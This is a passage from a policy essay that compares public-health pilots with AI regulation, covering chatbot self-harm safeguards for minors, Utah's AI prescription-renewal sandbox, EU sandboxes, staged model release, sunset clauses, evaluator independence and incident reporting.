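| Fewer go to hospital after self-harm | People often improve after an unusually bad week | Compare them with equally distressed minors still waiting for the safeguard |

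A fall in hospital visits only among users who already had the safeguard would be the most persuasive finding, because it would be unlikely if the safeguard did nothing. A rise in crisis-line referrals, which California's law will require companies to count, is much weaker evidence.

Researchers can also calculate how large an effect is plausible. Suppose that a company correctly identifies 70% of minors, its software catches 80% of crises, and 10% of the teenagers who see the crisis line contact it. The share of minors in crisis who reach the line is then

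0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056, or 5.6%.

If that contact halves their risk of attempting suicide, attempts fall by 2.8%. Safer replies would reach many more minors in crisis, 56% of them, and if they cut the risk by a tenth, they would prevent roughly another 5.6% of attempts, for a total of about 8%. A company that reported a 35% fall would need to explain how these safeguards could achieve it. Insite's evaluators faced the same difficulty because the site supervised such a small share of local injections.

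If a company introduces the safeguard to randomly chosen groups in turn, most of the rival explanations in the table become easy to exclude. Hiding and switching remain possible because the safeguard itself could cause them. Researchers need information from outside the company to detect them.

### Utah's prescription pilot

The regulatory sandbox is a close AI counterpart to pilot-and-evaluate. It relaxes some rules for a company for a limited time while a regulator watches. In January 2026, Utah began letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 191 common drugs, each of which a licensed clinician must have previously prescribed.

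The permission lasts 12 months under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Doctronic must send monthly reports, including how often its doctors agree with the AI, and must pass on complaints and any harm it learns of. Patients can still sue. Either the state's AI office or Doctronic can end the arrangement at any time for any reason. This lets the state act quickly if patients are in danger, but it also lets Doctronic leave before unwelcome results accumulate.

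After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the state Department of Commerce's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every prescription renewal at that stage, so the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence about what would happen if the AI worked alone.

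TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the pilot's results after five months. Doctors' agreement with the AI is a stand-in for patients' health, and it could be misleading because a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may simply go along with it. Doctors could make their own decisions before seeing the recommendation, and someone outside the company could track the patients' health.

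The agreement's main terms do not specify what result would justify changing the law permanently. Most of the data come from the company, although outside testers looked for ways to abuse the system and found possible weaknesses. The state and the company agreed to collect core safety data first and measure most benefits later. This order protects patients, but the 12 months could end before anyone knows whether the service helps them.

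Unlike most decisions in the table, this one could have been tested in an ethical randomised trial. While doctors were checking every renewal, Utah could have randomly assigned requests to the AI service or the usual route and compared errors, delays and missed doses. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot in April, a dispute in which a trial would have given both sides better evidence.

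### European sandboxes and staged release

The European Union's AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by August 2026. By August 2025 only Spain did, and the EU later postponed the deadline by a year, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Spain's sandbox has taken 12 high-risk systems. If careful companies were the most likely to apply, selection bias would limit even a successful sandbox's value as evidence about the wider market, where the rules could be harder to follow and the products less safe.

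In a staged release, which resembles a small pilot, a company gives a model to a small group first and widens access if the early results are good. Anthropic does something similar when it reserves the less restricted version of its best model for approved organisations. A staged release can give defenders time to fix weaknesses that the model finds. It works only while the company controls the model, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded its trained parameters.

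Some companies have written stopping rules. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the "critical" level of danger until it specifies safeguards. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that such frameworks typically lack numerical limits on risk, and that outsiders had done little to check whether companies followed them. The company usually decides whether its own model has reached a danger threshold. Staged release would be closer to a proper pilot if an outside evaluator made that judgement and the company published in advance which results would stop the next stage.

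### When should an AI rule expire?

A sunset clause helped Scotland's alcohol law pass parliament and survive in court, and it guaranteed a second vote. For AI, the effect of such a clause depends on what happens if nobody votes. When Utah's permission for Doctronic ends, the ordinary medical rules apply again, but when a safety law expires, its protection disappears, so opponents only have to block renewal. Expiry dates therefore suit permissions, as well as restrictions that might prove needlessly burdensome, but they are dangerous for protections against irreversible harm.

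A legislature could make such protections permanent but set an expiry date for their technical details. Several governments apply their rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but developers can now also improve results by using more computation when a model answers. If the threshold expired, lawmakers would have to reconsider it, while the duty itself would remain. The expiry period should start when the rule takes effect, as it did in Scotland.

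### Evaluators, comparison groups and incident reports

Evaluators with a stake in the answer caused problems in both Vancouver and Alberta, and AI policy has the same problem. *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of policy reports by US states, found that industry had disproportionate weight on the committees that contributed to the reports. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence in public comments to US regulators, distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choice towards a policy they prefer, from "honest brokers", who use it to broaden the choice. Governments can make it easier for evaluators to act as honest brokers by choosing them independently of the company, publishing their analysis plans in advance and denying the company a veto over what they report.

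Comparison groups carry over very well within a product, because a company can randomly vary a safeguard among millions of users. They carry over less well to state laws, because a developer will probably use the same safety procedures nationwide. When New York's and Illinois's rules for frontier developers start in 2027, people in Texas would then get much the same protection as people in New York. No comparison group is possible for a worldwide catastrophe.

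Incident reporting is the easiest method to copy, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend it for AI. It is good at revealing new kinds of harm but poor at measuring trends. Suppose companies have 1,000 incidents in one year and report 10%, then have 600 the next year and report 20%. Reports rise from 100 to 120 even though incidents fall by 40%. Regulators therefore need to know how much people used the systems and how thoroughly companies looked for problems.

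Legal definitions can also leave gaps in incident reporting. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue that European regulators must interpret the Act's reporting duty according to its purpose, or similar incidents could go unreported. Companies have a reason not to investigate, since written warnings can hurt them in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to businesses against putting such concerns in writing. A law that requires these records and protects whistleblowers would weaken that incentive.

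### Where the comparison with public health fails

Harm reduction often permits a managed risk, as needle exchanges and Insite did, and supporters had to show that these programmes were safe. Most proposed AI rules instead restrict products that companies already sell, so the government usually has to show that the products are dangerous. *Regulating AI* describes a precautionary alternative, in which promoters of a technology would have to show that its benefits justify its spread.

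The burden of proof should depend on how bad and how permanent a mistake would be, because always placing it on companies or always on governments would be unfair. Companies could never prove that a chatbot never contributes to a suicide, and governments might be able to prove that a model could cause a pandemic only after one had started. Courts may insist on something similar. EU measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains. Scotland's alcohol law had to pass much the same test.

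Harm reduction for AI would leave useful products available and reduce the damage they can do. Examples include making a chatbot less sycophantic and much of what Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience.

AI models also change faster than public-health tools such as clean needles. Clean needles worked the same way in 2003 as in 1990, so old studies remained useful, but new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was still running. Evaluators can partly solve this problem by studying safeguards that outlast a model, such as crisis referrals or DNA screening.

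Public-health pilots are hardest to copy for AI harms that allow no second attempt. A government could try Insite because it could close the site, and Scotland could try a minimum price because the law would lapse if it failed. Officials can learn from a pilot only if people can survive its failure and correct it. For loss of control, they can pilot the parts whose failure would be limited, such as monitoring, isolation and shutdown procedures, but they cannot safely learn from a failure of the whole system.

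### Research as a reason to wait

Tobacco companies, aspirin makers and Canada's health minister all responded to unwelcome evidence by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues tried to show how familiar such language is by asking readers to guess the sources of a 1965 defence of tobacco, a 1990 argument against climate action and the 2024 letter from members of Congress about SB 1047.

The resemblance, though striking, is weak evidence of bad faith, because sincere people also ask for evidence before they support a costly law. A better test is whether the people asking for evidence say which finding would change their minds, help look for it and accept a deadline. During the debate over SB 1047, an article in Transformer, which covers AI policy, suggested a similar test. It recommended "if-then commitments", under which specified protections apply once a model shows a specified dangerous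 ability, and questioned the motives of people who demand evidence but refuse to name a trigger.

Newsom did reasonably well on this test. He vetoed the bill in September 2024 and immediately asked named experts for a report, which they delivered in June 2025. By January 2026, California had a narrower law in force, covering disclosure and incident reporting. The delay was about 16 months, compared with four years for the aspirin label.

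### Good evidence does not protect a policy

Governments have also ended measures without waiting for the results, as Alberta did with consumption sites, or despite them, as Australia's Northern Territory did with its minimum alcohol price. The European Commission announced its plan to revise the AI Act before the law was fully in force, and commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026). Some of the changes may be sensible, but nobody could yet have evaluated how the full law worked.

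In 1998 the Clinton administration accepted that needle exchanges worked but still refused to fund them. AI policy has a milder version of this problem. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May 2026 that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is still agree on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on these measures. More evidence about catastrophic risk would not remove this obstacle, because people already support the measures whatever they believe about the risk.

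A legislature could make inaction harder by writing into the law what must follow from a finding, which Congress did not do for needle exchange. An AI law could bring a safeguard into force automatically when an independent evaluator finds that a model has a specified ability, unless legislators vote to stop it. If the test for that ability were a poor proxy for the danger, the law could automatically repeat the low-tar mistake, so evaluators would need the power to replace a test once they had evidence that it no longer tracked the danger.
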